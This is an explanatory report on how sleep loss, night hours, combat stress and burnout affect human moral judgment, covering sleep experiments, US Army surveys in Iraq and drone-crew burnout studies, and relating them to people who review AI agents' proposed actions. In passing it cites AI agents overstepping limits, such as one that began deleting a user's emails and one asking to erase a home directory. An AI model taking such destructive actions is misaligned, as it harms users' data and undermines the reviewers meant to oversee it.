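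Their average P-score was 51.3 by day and 45.9 at night. The share of points for rules and social order rose from 23.0 to 26.8, and the share for personal interest hardly changed. The drop of 5.4 in the P-score equals 2.7 of the fifty points. A person who replaced one second-ranked principle with a rule in one of the five dilemmas would lose three points.

Even this small drop may be an overestimate. Everyone took the daytime test last, after up to two earlier attempts, so practice may have raised their daytime scores. The study also compared bluish and warm white lighting. The P-score was significantly lower at night than by day only under the warm light, but scores under the two kinds of light did not reliably differ, so this is weak evidence that bluish light helps.

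The test's designers regard reasoning from rules as less mature than reasoning from principles, but a reviewer who relies on rules may do no worse. The rule "Never delete anything outside the project folder" gives the right answer when the agent asks to erase the home directory. Rules help less with the agent that asked to send raw invoice rows to the auditor, because that request looked permissible on its own. If tired people fall back on rules, their reviews will suffer mainly in cases the rules do not cover.

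### Noticing a moral problem after one short night

People can weigh a moral issue only if they notice it. In *Sleep and moral awareness*, Barnes, Gunia and Wagner (2015) tested whether losing sleep affects this, using 90 business students in Singapore. They emailed 49 of the students a short mood survey every hour from 11 pm to 8 am. These students slept about 4.4 hours, compared with 6.4 hours for the rest. The next morning, all the students read a scenario in which someone behaved unethically and rated how far it raised moral issues. Those who had been emailed overnight averaged 3.73 out of 5, and the rest averaged 4.11.

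Ratings also varied more among the short sleepers, as we would expect if a few of them missed the issue almost entirely while most saw it as clearly as usual. But the difference in averages was barely statistically significant, and ten emails in one night might make people less willing to think hard about a questionnaire even if they lost no sleep.

Barnes and colleagues also had 127 Americans keep a diary for four days. Participants were less aware of moral issues on days after they had slept less, a pattern that lasting differences between good and bad sleepers can't explain. A further study used Google searches from 2008 to 2013. Americans sleep about 40 minutes less on the night the clocks go forward, and on the following Monday they searched less for words such as "honesty" and "fraud", while searches in general did not reliably fall. Searches are a very indirect measure of moral awareness,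 since people can recognise a fraud without searching for the word.

### Cheating after short sleep

Sleepy people seem somewhat more likely to cheat for their own gain. *Lack of sleep and unethical conduct* (Barnes, Schaubroeck and colleagues, 2011) linked shorter sleep to unethical behaviour in laboratory studies. In its surveys across a variety of workplaces, supervisors also reported more unethical behaviour from employees who slept little or badly.

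The workplace survey can't show that lost sleep caused the misconduct. A job with impossible targets, for example, could both keep people up late and push them to cut corners. Barnes and colleagues' explanation is also doubtful, because it relies on the same theory of self-control as decision fatigue. The link between sleep and misconduct could still be real for other reasons. Christopher Barnes, who led the study, concluded in *Lack of sleep may produce unethical behavior, management research shows* (2012) that managers who impose long or unpredictable hours may be encouraging misconduct without realising it.

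In 2023, David Dickinson and David Masclet came closer to showing that lost sleep causes changes in moral decisions by controlling how much participants slept. Participants cheated more after a week of five to six hours a night, according to *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a 2025 review. Many people sleep only a little more than that in an ordinary working week. But the review covered few other experiments on ethical decisions.

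### Three in the morning

Dickinson (2026), in *Nighttime Ethics*, tested whether the time of day itself makes people less ethical. 105 young adults completed the same paid tasks online between 3 and 5 pm on one day and between 3 and 5 am on another, in random order. They averaged about 7.4 hours of sleep a night during the week of the study, as measured by sleep trackers. Their sleepiness was 4.02 in the afternoon and 7.39 at night on a nine-point scale, where 7 means sleepy but with no difficulty staying awake.

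In the first task, people imagined rolling a die and reported the number. Reporting a one paid $1, rising to $5 for a five, but a six paid nothing. Nobody could check these reports, and lying took money only from the research budget. Significantly more people reported a five at night than in the afternoon.

This result is tentative. Average winnings, which Dickinson chose in advance as the main measure for this task, did not reliably rise. The share of top reports was an exploratory measure and the only one of seven outcomes to show an effect of the night. If the night affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one passing the usual test of significance. The size of the effect is also very uncertain. If 25% of people reported a five in the afternoon, the estimate implies that about 40% would at night, but the margin of error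 runs from almost no change to more than double the afternoon share.

People were also more likely to report a five the second time they did the task, whichever time of day came first. Perhaps by then they knew which number paid best before they imagined the roll. Cellini and colleagues saw a similar change in students who had not lost sleep. They asked the students at 9 am and again at 5 pm whether they would commit everyday wrongs, such as lying or stealing. The share of answers in favour rose from about 38% to 48%, even though the students were less sleepy in the afternoon, and a midday nap made no reliable difference. Effects like these would distort a study that always tested the sleepy condition second, but Dickinson's random order and statistical adjustment should separate them from any effect of the night.

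In Dickinson's second task, lying took money from another person. Participants flipped a coin ten times and earned $1 for each head they reported, while an anonymous partner received the rest of $10. Honest reports would average five heads. Participants reported an average of 5.56 in the afternoon and 5.33 at night, so they cheated a little at both times, and no more when sleepy.

The data did not support Dickinson's prediction that the night would bring out people's usual tendencies, making those who admitted to more unethical habits behave worse and the others behave better. If anything, top die reports increased more among people with better ethics scores, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

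### Choosing for other people

Dickinson's third task is the most relevant because a reviewer usually decides about someone else's files, money or privacy. The task was a version of the trolley problem with real money at stake. Other participants' earnings lay on the two tracks, and the decision-maker could pull a lever to change which earnings the trolley wiped out. The decision-makers' choices did not affect their own pay. Everyone faced 15 scenarios in each session.

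People took longer to decide at night but made much the same choices. About three-quarters of choices were utilitarian, meaning they protected the larger number of people, and the estimated effect of the night on that share was zero to two decimal places. Clearly immoral choices, such as diverting a trolley towards the larger group, made up fewer than 10% of the total both by day and at night. Because these choices were rare, the study could have missed a moderate increase. If 5% of choices were immoral by day, the margin of error would still allow 8 or 9% at night.

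Cellini and colleagues also found that students rated sacrificing one person to save several as less morally acceptable in the afternoon than in the morning, but their choices about what they said they would do stayed the same. We should therefore be cautious about predicting choices from experiments that measure only judgments or reasons.

| Experiment | Sleep or time of day | Speed | Reasoning | Cheating for own gain | Decisions affecting others |
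|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killgore and colleagues | 53 hours awake | Slower on personal dilemmas | – | – | Views of what is acceptable changed in some people |
| Olsen, Pallesen and Eid | About 2.5 hours a night for five days | – | Less principled, more rule-based | – | – |
| Sunde and colleagues | Second of three night shifts | – | Slightly less principled | – | – |
| Dickinson and Masclet | 5–6 hours a night for a week | – | – | More cheating | – |
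| Dickinson | 3–5 am | Slower on trolley choices | – | More top die reports, no change when a partner paid | No detectable change |

Only the experiment with the most severe sleep loss changed what people were willing to accept in dilemmas about others, and the effect depended on the person. Cheating and styles of reasoning changed after milder sleep loss. These comparisons are rough because each experiment used different people and tasks, and none measured all four outcomes.

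### From dilemmas to approval prompts

A written dilemma states the moral problem, such as a trolley that will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever. An approval prompt may show only a command and a tidy description, so the reviewer has to work out that someone could get hurt. Experiments with dilemmas therefore leave out much of the noticing and understanding that a real review requires. The Norwegian cadets who listed fewer problems and the Singapore students who saw less wrong in a scenario had a task closer to a reviewer's. A tired engineer with excellent principles might still fail to notice that a prompt raises a moral problem.

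Dilemmas also lack right answers, often by design. In *To kill or not to kill*, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 studies of tests that use life-and-death decisions. They chose such decisions partly because people disagree about them. Most approval prompts do have right answers. For example, erasing a home directory that the user wanted to keep is a mistake. Without right answers, researchers can't calculate a catch rate, or determine whether someone has become worse at telling good actions from bad ones or readier to approve. The West Point sorting task that UT News described had right answers but no moral content.

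How well these tests predict behaviour is also uncertain. Ni and colleagues judged the Defining Issues Test to be sound but narrow, and they found that researchers had rarely checked different moral tests against one another. An earlier analysis they cite found that people with more developed moral reasoning also tend to behave more honestly and altruistically. But that analysis compared different people, so it doesn't show that someone whose P-score falls five points overnight will behave worse the next morning.

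The stakes differ too. Sunde and colleagues' participants faced no real consequences, and Dickinson's could cost a stranger only a few dollars. A tired reviewer might try harder knowing that a wrong answer could delete a customer's records. But a reviewer may also face hundreds of prompts on which nothing bad ever happens, while Dickinson's participants made only 15 trolley choices in a session.

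Reviewers rarely profit from a harmful action, but they can save time and effort by approving actions without reading them, a temptation that the trolley tasks don't include. If their job is to confirm that they have checked each action, approving one unread is a small lie for their own benefit. The lie may seem as harmless as misreporting a die roll, because most actions are safe and reviewers don't see anyone who is harmed. But sometimes there is a victim, as in the coin task. Dickinson's results suggest that sleepiness might encourage the lie when it seems to hurt nobody, but might not when the reviewer has a particular person in mind.

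## Do soldiers under combat stress behave less ethically?

The people in Dickinson's experiment could cost a stranger a few dollars at most, but American soldiers in Iraq could do civilians serious harm. The soldiers were often short of sleep, frightened or angry. In 2006 and 2007, the US Army asked some of them whether they had seriously harmed civilians.

### How the army asked

The questions were part of a regular survey by the Mental Health Advisory Teams, groups of army specialists who studied the morale, mental health and sleep of soldiers at war. Commanders in Iraq asked the fourth team to include ethics for the first time, so that the army could improve its training. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, reports that 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines took part in 2006. The fifth team repeated the questions in autumn 2007 and analysed answers from 2,195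 soldiers.

Both surveys were anonymous. *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07*, by Cooper, Newton and Yarvis, reports that the units' own mental-health staff handed out the questionnaires in 2006. Soldiers said how often they had insulted or cursed at non-combatants, and how often they had damaged or destroyed private property or hit or kicked a non-combatant "when it was not necessary". They also said whether they would report a member of their own unit for various offences.

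The U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) describes two limits of its data. Nobody had validated the ethics questions, for example by checking the answers against other evidence of how soldiers behaved. The sample was also not random. Eight brigades each had to provide 25 soldiers from each of ten companies, and local commanders and medical staff chose whom to send, depending on the day's missions. Most came from front-line units, so we can't use their answers to estimate how common misconduct was among the roughly 138,000 American soldiers in Iraq. The report therefore mainly compares groups within the survey.

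From 2009, the teams improved their sampling by choosing whole platoons at random, but this made it easier to work out who had given which answers. The U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team 9 (MHAT 9)* (2013) explains that the teams then dropped questions about possible war crimes so that soldiers would not incriminate themselves. Because later teams stopped asking about ethics, the ethics figures for the whole of Iraq cover only two years.

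### What soldiers reported

The fifth team adjusted both years' figures to describe a typical respondent, a junior male soldier nine months into a deployment.

| Answer | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants at least once | 34.6% | 33.0% |
| Needlessly damaged or destroyed property at least once | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Needlessly hit or kicked a non-combatant at least once | 5.3% | 6.1% |
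| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45.5% | 41.2% |
| Would report a comrade for stealing from a non-combatant | 38.9% | 34.8% |

Of these changes, only the falls in willingness to report a killing or a theft were statistically significant. The 2006 figure for killings is in some doubt, because HuffPost wrote at the time that just over half of soldiers would report one.

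The misconduct figures depend on what each soldier thought necessary. A soldier who kicked in a door and still thought it justified would not have counted it as misconduct. Some soldiers may also have withheld misconduct even though their answers were anonymous, so the true rates could well be higher.

### The link with mental health

The U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), in the edition that covers both Iraq and Afghanistan, reports that about 18% of soldiers in the 2007 survey screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress. Of these soldiers, 48.4% said they had insulted or cursed at non-combatants, compared with 26.5% of the others, and 19.1% said they had needlessly damaged property, compared with 9.9%. In the 2006 survey, soldiers who screened positive were also twice as likely as the others to have hit or kicked a non-combatant, according to the Los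 Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

Soldiers who spend more time off base meet more civilians and tend to have worse mental health. The fifth team allowed for this by comparing soldiers who spent the same number of hours a week outside the base, and the link between worse mental health and unethical behavior remained.

The surveys questioned each soldier only once, so they can't show whether distress or misconduct came first. Distress may weaken a soldier's self-restraint, but misconduct could also cause distress. *Battlefield ethics training* discusses "moral injury", the lasting guilt and shame that people can suffer after doing, seeing or failing to prevent something they believe is deeply wrong. For example, a soldier who beat a prisoner in May might be depressed by September because of it. Soldiers who are frank about their symptoms may also be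 franker about their misconduct, which would produce a link even if neither caused the other.

Combat offers another explanation, because it could cause both the distress and the misconduct.

### How combat can create a misleading link

Statisticians call a common cause of this kind a confounder. Suppose 1,000 soldiers go to war, where 200 see heavy combat and 800 see light combat. Heavy combat causes post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 40% of soldiers and light combat in 5%. PTSD is a lasting condition that can include flashbacks, nightmares and constant alertness to danger. Suppose also that 20% of soldiers in heavy combat and 2.5% of those in light combat mistreat a civilian, and that PTSD has no effect on whether a soldier does so.

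| Invented soldiers | With PTSD | Of whom mistreated a civilian | Without PTSD | Of whom mistreated a civilian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy combat | 80 | 16 (20%) | 120 | 24 (20%) |
| Light combat | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 760 | 19 (2.5%) |
| All | 120 | 17 (14%) | 880 | 43 (5%) |

In the bottom row, soldiers with PTSD are almost three times as likely as the other soldiers to have mistreated someone. This is only because two-thirds of them saw heavy combat, compared with about one in seven of the others. Among soldiers who saw the same amount of combat, the difference disappears.

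Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, made this kind of comparison with real soldiers. In 2008 they surveyed 421 randomly selected members of one brigade in Iraq. Of these, 28 reported mistreatment, which the survey defined as needlessly damaging property or needlessly hitting or kicking a non-combatant.

Forty-two of the soldiers screened positive for PTSD. Eight of these 42 reported mistreatment and 34 did not, while among the other 379 soldiers 20 did and 359 did not. The odds ratio compares the odds of mistreatment in the two groups:

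$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{8/34}{20/359} \approx 4.2$$

A ratio of 1 would mean PTSD made no difference. Warner and colleagues then re-estimated the ratios with a statistical model that adjusted for combat exposure, depression, time off base, age, sex, rank, education and earlier deployments.

| Factor | Odds ratio for mistreatment, alone | Odds ratio, with the other factors held constant |
|---|---|---|
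| PTSD | 4.22 | 1.00 |
| Depression | 3.65 | 2.88 |
| More than 20 hours a week off base | 2.89 | 1.11 |
| Each extra point of combat exposure | 1.08 | 1.07 |

The link with PTSD disappeared, as it does for the invented soldiers. Combat exposure kept almost all of its effect, which is larger than it looks because the odds ratio of 1.07 is for a single point on a scale from 0 to 45. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week off base scored about 11 points higher than the rest, a difference that roughly doubles the odds of mistreatment.

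The odds ratio of 1.00 for PTSD is weak evidence that PTSD and mistreatment are unrelated. The model estimated the effects of nine factors with only 28 soldiers who reported mistreatment, or about three per factor, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten. A rough calculation from the counts suggests the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.4, and the real margin is probably wider.

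The result for depression is also hard to dismiss, because its odds ratio was still 2.88 after adjustment and only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Depression and PTSD share symptoms such as poor sleep and trouble concentrating, so with so few cases, an effect estimated for one may partly belong to the other. Warner and colleagues had good grounds for disputing the popular belief that PTSD makes soldiers abuse civilians, but their data don't rule out an effect of distress in general.

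A larger study had a similar result for PTSD. *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) estimated how strongly each of several factors predicted misconduct after accounting for the others. The coefficient was 0.30 for aggression, 0.14 for having witnessed atrocities, 0.13 for having fought and only 0.04 for PTSD. If these are standardised, as is usual in such comparisons, a soldier who was one standard deviation more aggressive than another would be expected to score 0.30 standard deviations higher on misconduct.

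But the finding on aggression is partly circular. Cursing at civilians and kicking them is aggressive, so we should expect a measure of aggression to predict it. The finding does little to explain what caused the soldiers' aggression, which might well have been stress.

The fifth team's data on repeated deployments also suggest that poor mental health does not automatically lead to misconduct. Among sergeants and other non-commissioned officers, about 27% of those on a third or fourth deployment screened positive for a mental-health problem, compared with about 19% of those on a second. Yet the team found no relationship between the number of deployments and unethical behaviour. But only 129 soldiers were on a third or fourth deployment, so the team could have missed a moderate increase in misconduct.

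### What it is about combat

Stress may still cause misconduct even if combat predicts it better than PTSD does. PTSD is a lasting condition, and the questionnaire asked about symptoms over the past month, so it could easily miss the fear or rage a soldier felt for ten minutes after a bomb went off. Warner and colleagues mention veterans who described uncontrollable rage after losing a close friend. Holding combat constant removes the misleading link between PTSD and misconduct, but it can't show whether combat leads to misconduct through such short bursts of emotion.

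The U.S. Army's fifth team found some evidence that soldiers under combat stress behave less ethically. Soldiers reported more misconduct as their deployments went on, mainly because they had seen more combat. Each of nine kinds of experience could account for the rise in insults on its own. These included coming under sniper fire, seeing dead or badly injured Americans, handling human remains, and facing a threat when the rules on using force did not allow a response.

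But combat also gives soldiers more opportunities to behave badly, and the survey counted anyone who had done so even once. Suppose a soldier has a 1% chance of insulting a civilian on any patrol. The chance of at least one insult in n patrols is

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

which is about 10% after ten patrols and 39% after fifty. The busier soldier looks four times worse, although their conduct on any single patrol is exactly the same. Controlling for hours off base deals with some of this problem, but an hour spent searching houses involves more difficult encounters than an hour in a guarded convoy.

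Some of the apparent effect of combat could also be due to bad leadership in a few companies that saw heavy combat. In the 2007 survey, which company a soldier belonged to explained about 45% of the variation in combat experience, so soldiers who had seen heavy combat often shared the same officers, losses and ideas about how to treat civilians.

### Ninety minutes of ethics training

After the 2007 survey, the general commanding American forces in central Iraq ordered ethics training for every soldier under his command. It took 60 to 90 minutes. Officers taught their immediate subordinates, who then taught theirs, and so on down the ranks. Each group watched short clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and discussed what they should do in similar situations, using a script that covered the laws of war, the treatment of civilians and the duty to report violations.

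Warner and colleagues evaluated the training by comparing their 421 soldiers with 397 from the same brigade who had answered the army's survey before it. The share who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who reported insulting non-combatants fell from 29.7% to 20.7%. Reports of hitting or kicking someone fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, though this could have been due to chance. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%, and for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant from 41.6% to 64.4%.

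These are large changes for so short a session, but the whole brigade took the training, so the study had no control group of untrained soldiers over the same months. The surveys were also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't track how individual soldiers' answers changed between them.

Something else might therefore have changed in the meantime. The first group had been in Iraq for three or four months, and the second for about ten to twelve. The fifth team found that misconduct in Iraq generally rose until the ninth or tenth month and then declined, perhaps as soldiers looked forward to going home. That decline alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because several of the problems in the survey eased late in a deployment but generally remained more common than at the start.

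A more serious possibility is that the fighting had eased before the second survey, in which case we would expect less misconduct even without training. About half of each group had come under attack or ambush at some point, even though the second group had been there roughly three times as long, which suggests that the later months may have been calmer. Warner and colleagues point out that the second group had seen more combat, which should have made its conduct worse. But the combat questions apparently covered the whole deployment, while the second survey asked about misconduct only in the past three months.

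The training had also taught soldiers which answers their leaders wanted. Warner and colleagues think this had little influence, because the survey was anonymous and came three months or more after the session. Their best evidence may be that the share of soldiers who reported seeing a comrade mistreat a non-combatant also fell, from 8.6% to 2.9%. Soldiers have less reason to hide a comrade's misconduct than their own, though loyalty to the unit could still keep them quiet. The training probably helped, but the study can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

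### Objecting to what someone else does

Most of the survey questions concern the soldier's own conduct, such as hitting a civilian, which has little in common with a reviewer's job. The questions about reporting a comrade come closest to it, because the soldier has to recognise that someone else has done wrong and then object, even though staying silent would be easier. Similarly, an engineer who refuses an agent's request may hold up a project and irritate the colleagues waiting for it.

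Unlike a refusal, a report comes too late to prevent the harm. Warner and colleagues also asked whether soldiers had stopped a comrade from mistreating a non-combatant, which is closer to refusing. Before the training, 34 soldiers had witnessed mistreatment and 20 had stopped it. Afterwards, 12 had witnessed it and 12 had stopped it. If everyone who stopped mistreatment was also counted as a witness, the share of witnesses who intervened rose from 59% to 100%. This share resembles a catch rate, but it is based on very few people, some of whom may have seen several incidents and stopped only one.

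People's morale can improve while they become less willing to object. Between 2006 and 2007, the share of soldiers who rated their unit's morale as high nearly doubled on the adjusted figures, and fewer said that stress had limited their work. Willingness to report a killing fell over the same year. This did not surprise the fifth team, since soldiers who feel close to their comrades are reluctant to report them. Many other things changed in Iraq that year, so two surveys can't prove that good morale reduces reporting. But an employer who measured only how reviewers felt could miss a decline in how often they objected.

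Stress may also make people less willing to object. An analysis of the 2007 survey, cited by Warner and colleagues, found that soldiers who had been in Iraq longer were less willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant. Longer time in Iraq brings more combat, more exhaustion and closer friendships, and the analysis doesn't separate their effects. The survey also recorded only what soldiers thought they would do, and it is much easier to tick "agree" on an anonymous form than to name a friend to an investigator.

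Loyalty should be less of an obstacle for someone reviewing an AI agent than for a soldier, since refusing the agent's request doesn't send a friend to prison. Pressure to approve the request is more likely to come from the people who want the work finished.

### Would machines behave better?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used the 2006 survey to argue for giving machines a larger role in war. His hypothesis is that if fear and anger lead soldiers to mistreat civilians, autonomous weapons that feel neither might one day behave better. According to ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008), Arkin told the army that engineers could build robots without an instinct for self-preservation, so that they would not lash out in fear. He also suggested that robots working alongside soldiers could watch for violations and report them,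 which could help if fewer than half of soldiers would report a comrade for killing an innocent person.

Critics reply that taking people out of war also takes out moral judgment, according to The Fiscal Times' *Here's Why Robots Could Humanize War* (2014). A summary published by Georgia Tech (2009) notes that robots with no desire for revenge would also have no sympathy or empathy, and pity may be what stops a frightened soldier from firing. Arkin doesn't want all-robot armies. In the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, he argues that people need to be on the battlefield to understand how horrible war can be.

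The surveys offer some support for Arkin's premise, since misconduct was more common among soldiers who were angry or had seen heavy combat. But they didn't cover machines, so they can't show that a machine would do better. Machines can cause harm without emotion, as the agent that began deleting Summer Yue's emails did. And if a 90-minute discussion did cut needless damage by more than half, soldiers' misconduct can be reduced without replacing them.

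Arkin's argument also compares a soldier and a machine doing the same job, while a reviewer checks what a machine has already proposed. An angry soldier can do harm that a robot in the same place would not, but an angry reviewer can mostly just approve a harmful action that the agent would have taken anyway or block a useful one. Using these surveys as an argument against human review would require showing that stressed people stop objecting to harmful actions, and there is much less evidence of that than of misconduct.

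### From the battlefield to the desk

Desk reviewers don't normally face the conditions that best predicted misconduct in these surveys. An engineer approving file deletions is not under fire, and the person who might be harmed is not in the room. The 48.4% figure is therefore not a sound forecast of how distressed reviewers would behave. Armed-drone crews are a closer comparison because they also work at screens far from enemy fire, and laboratory experiments better isolate the immediate effects of stress on judgment.

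The surveys' less dramatic questions may be more relevant to office work. The fifth team asked soldiers whether stress or emotional problems had made them work less carefully than usual in the past four weeks. More soldiers said yes as their deployments went on, and the amount of combat they had seen did not account for the increase. Soldiers who were an hour short of sleep each day also reported more such problems. Careless work is much closer to what a worn-down reviewer might do than kicking a civilian is, and people can become careless without being in combat.

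Soldiers in the 2007 survey slept an average of 5.6 hours a day and thought they needed 6.4 to feel rested. Both figures were below the seven or eight hours that the U.S. Army considered necessary for good performance. Junior soldiers who were short of sleep were more likely to report having made a mistake or had an accident because of sleepiness. Officers who were short of sleep reported slightly fewer mistakes and accidents. The survey team suspected that officers underestimated the problem, as people who were short of sleep did in laboratory studies.

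In Afghanistan in 2013, 18.4% of soldiers told the U.S. Army's ninth team that they had fallen asleep on guard duty. Guard duty resembles supervising a running AI agent more than a street patrol does, because it involves long hours of watching for something that rarely happens. Among soldiers who slept three hours or less, 21.7% reported an accident or mistake due to sleepiness that had affected the mission, compared with 6.5% at five hours and 1.0% at seven. The ninth team used a random sample of front-line platoons, but here too combat could explain some of the difference, since units on the busiest missions probably slept least and had the most chances to make mistakes.

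None of these surveys recorded how many decisions a soldier got right. A soldier who searched a hundred houses without harming anyone and then smashed a television would be counted only as having damaged property. To calculate a catch rate or a false alarm rate, the army's teams would have had to follow soldiers on patrol and count their chances to object.

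## How worn down are the crews who fly armed drones?

The crews of armed drones watch screens for hours, far from danger, like an engineer reviewing an AI agent's actions. They must sometimes decide quickly whether to use lethal force. In the US Air Force, the core crew of a Predator or its larger successor, the Reaper, is a pilot and a sensor operator, who sit side by side in a ground control station. *Facets of Occupational Burnout Among U.S. Air Force Active Duty* (Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas, 2011) lists telling valid targets from invalid ones among the sensor operator's duties, which is similar to a reviewer's task of telling dangerous actions from harmless ones.

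The main difference between drone crews and engineers who review AI actions is that the crews carry out the mission themselves. The pilot flies by hand when lining up a strike, avoiding bad weather or coping with an equipment failure. Approving a machine's proposals was not the main job of the crews in these surveys, although some armed forces now use AI to suggest targets. The crews also worked in pairs and in contact with intelligence staff and troops on the ground. A colleague might therefore catch one person's mistake, whereas the engineer may be the only person who reads an approval prompt.

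### How psychologists measure burnout

Wayne Chappelle, a psychologist at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, led or co-wrote most of the surveys of these crews. The researchers measured burnout with the general version of the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire with 16 statements such as "I feel burned out from my work". People say how often each statement applies to them, from never (0 points) to daily (6 points), and researchers add up the points separately for three scales.

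| Scale | Statements | What it covers | Cut-off in the Air Force surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | 5 | Feeling emotionally drained by work | High: 20 or more out of 30 |
| Cynicism | 5 | Indifference to the job, lost enthusiasm | High: 20 or more out of 30 |
| Professional efficacy | 6 | A sense of doing the job well | Low: 12 or less out of 36 |

A score of 20 over five statements averages four per statement, or having these feelings about once a week. The cut-offs are conventions, and someone who scores 19 is hardly better off than someone who scores 20.

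Few people meet the strict definition of burnout, which requires passing all three cut-offs at once. In *Sources and Levels of Stress among 70th Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Wing*, Prince, Chappelle and colleagues (2015) found high exhaustion in 15.6% of the wing's intelligence operators, but only 1.7% passed all three. A headline about burnout may therefore refer to a much larger group than those with the full syndrome.

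The scales also don't measure sleepiness or callousness. A person can sleep well and still feel drained by work. The cynicism statements are about the job, and a sensor operator who no longer cares about a career in drones may still care a great deal about hitting the wrong house. Chappelle told Live Science's *Drone Wars* that crews had shown no sign of becoming numb to killing.

### What the crews reported

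In a survey in 2010 and 2011, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress. Operational stress comes from the demands of keeping missions going, such as long hours, changing shifts and staff shortages. The full study covered 864 drone operators and 600 airmen in non-combat jobs, according to Live Science. WRVO's *High Levels Of 'Burnout' In U.S. Drone Pilots* (2011) reported that almost 30% of the drone pilots had what the military called burnout.

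These figures depend heavily on the cutoff researchers choose. *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford, 2018) reports that, in the same period, about 27% of drone operators in general described themselves as stressed and another 15% as very or extremely stressed. If the pilots answered similarly, most of the 46% were under some strain but not extreme strain.

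Ouma and colleagues reported scores on the three Maslach scales separately for 426 pilots and sensor operators, 296 on active duty and 130 in the National Guard or Reserve. Medical staff handed out anonymous questionnaires at work. The table compares the crews with the intelligence wing, where 1,822 people, or about 39%, answered an online survey in 2013.

| Group | People | High exhaustion | High cynicism | Low professional efficacy |
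|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crews on active duty | 296 | 26.4% | 16.2% | 5.1% |
| Drone crews in the Guard or Reserve | 130 | 13.8% | 6.9% | 2.3% |
| Intelligence operators | 1,223 | 15.6% | 14.4% | 8.0% |
| Support staff in the intelligence wing | 599 | 10.4% | 9.2% | 4.9% |

About a quarter of the active-duty crews were highly exhausted, but only one in twenty felt that they were doing the job badly. Exhausted crews could be wrong about their own work, though. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were often highly confident while missing defects.

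In 2012 the Air Force surveyed its drone crews online, and 1,094 people answered, about 49% of those it asked. They came from 18 squadrons, according to HuffPost. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues analysed burnout among these respondents in *Assessment of occupational burnout in United States Air Force Predator/Reaper "drone" operators*. Crews in special operations were significantly more exhausted and cynical than those in other commands. Prince and colleagues put the rates for drone operators at about 13% for high cynicism and 4% for low professional efficacy, close to the earlier figures.

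Several papers on drone crews seem to draw on this one round of survey answers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The low response rate is also a problem. Exhausted people might have ignored the emailed survey, or they might have been especially keen to answer it so they could complain, and the survey doesn't show which was more common.

### Long hours or images of war?

Drone crews mostly blamed their working conditions for their stress. Ouma and colleagues found that more than half attributed a moderate or large amount of their stress to shift work, while combat was not among the top sources. Chappelle, Swearingen and colleagues (2014), in *Occupational Health Screenings of U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Drone) Operators*, name long hours, rotating shifts and too few staff as the main causes in earlier surveys.

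We should be a little cautious about the causes people give for their stress. A pilot may find it easier to complain about the shift rota than to admit that a strike still troubles them. Ouma and colleagues note that distressed operators avoided mental-health care because they thought it would damage their careers. The surveys were anonymous, but some people may not have trusted that.

Comparing groups of crews can suggest why they are exhausted without relying on their own explanations. About 57% of active-duty crews reported working more than 50 hours a week, compared with 20% of Guard and Reserve crews, who flew the same types of aircraft. The published percentages for active-duty crews' hours add up to 109%, so the true share may be nearer 48%. Active-duty crews were also about twice as likely to be highly exhausted. Long hours are a plausible reason, but Guard and Reserve crews were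 also older and had fewer worries about their careers.

Staff in the intelligence wing, another comparison group, mostly analyse communications and other signals and rarely see images of combat. Among the wing's intelligence operators, high exhaustion was more common in women and in people who worked shifts, worked more than 50 hours a week or had been in the unit for over two years. Staff in a different wing, who study battlefield imagery, were considerably more exhausted. Prince and colleagues cite rates of 24–26% for that wing's intelligence operators, about the same as for active-duty drone crews.

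This could mean that seeing combat is exhausting after all, or it could reflect working hours, which were shorter in the signals wing. Only 19% of its intelligence operators worked more than 50 hours a week, compared with 39% of drone operators in the 2012 survey. As with the soldiers in Iraq, the two possible causes occur together, so comparing the groups' average exhaustion doesn't separate them. A more recent review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, cites preliminary evidence that crews who carry out strikes have more burnout than crews who only watch.

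### Post-traumatic stress

For *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) screened 1,084 operators and found that 47 of them, or 4.3%, reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. This is lower than the 10–18% they cite for military personnel returning from deployment, which suggests that images of war may not be the main problem for drone crews. Medical records had suggested a rate below 1%, but those count only people who sought help and received a diagnosis.

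The 4.3% is not comparable with rates based on the same questionnaire's total score, which runs from 17 to 85. Researchers often treat a score of 50 or more as a sign of high risk. An earlier survey of 670 drone operators found that 5% scored that high, but in the newer survey only 17 people, or 1.6%, did. In the signals wing, whose members seldom saw a battlefield, the rate was 1.9% for both intelligence operators and support staff, so drone crews were no worse off by this measure.

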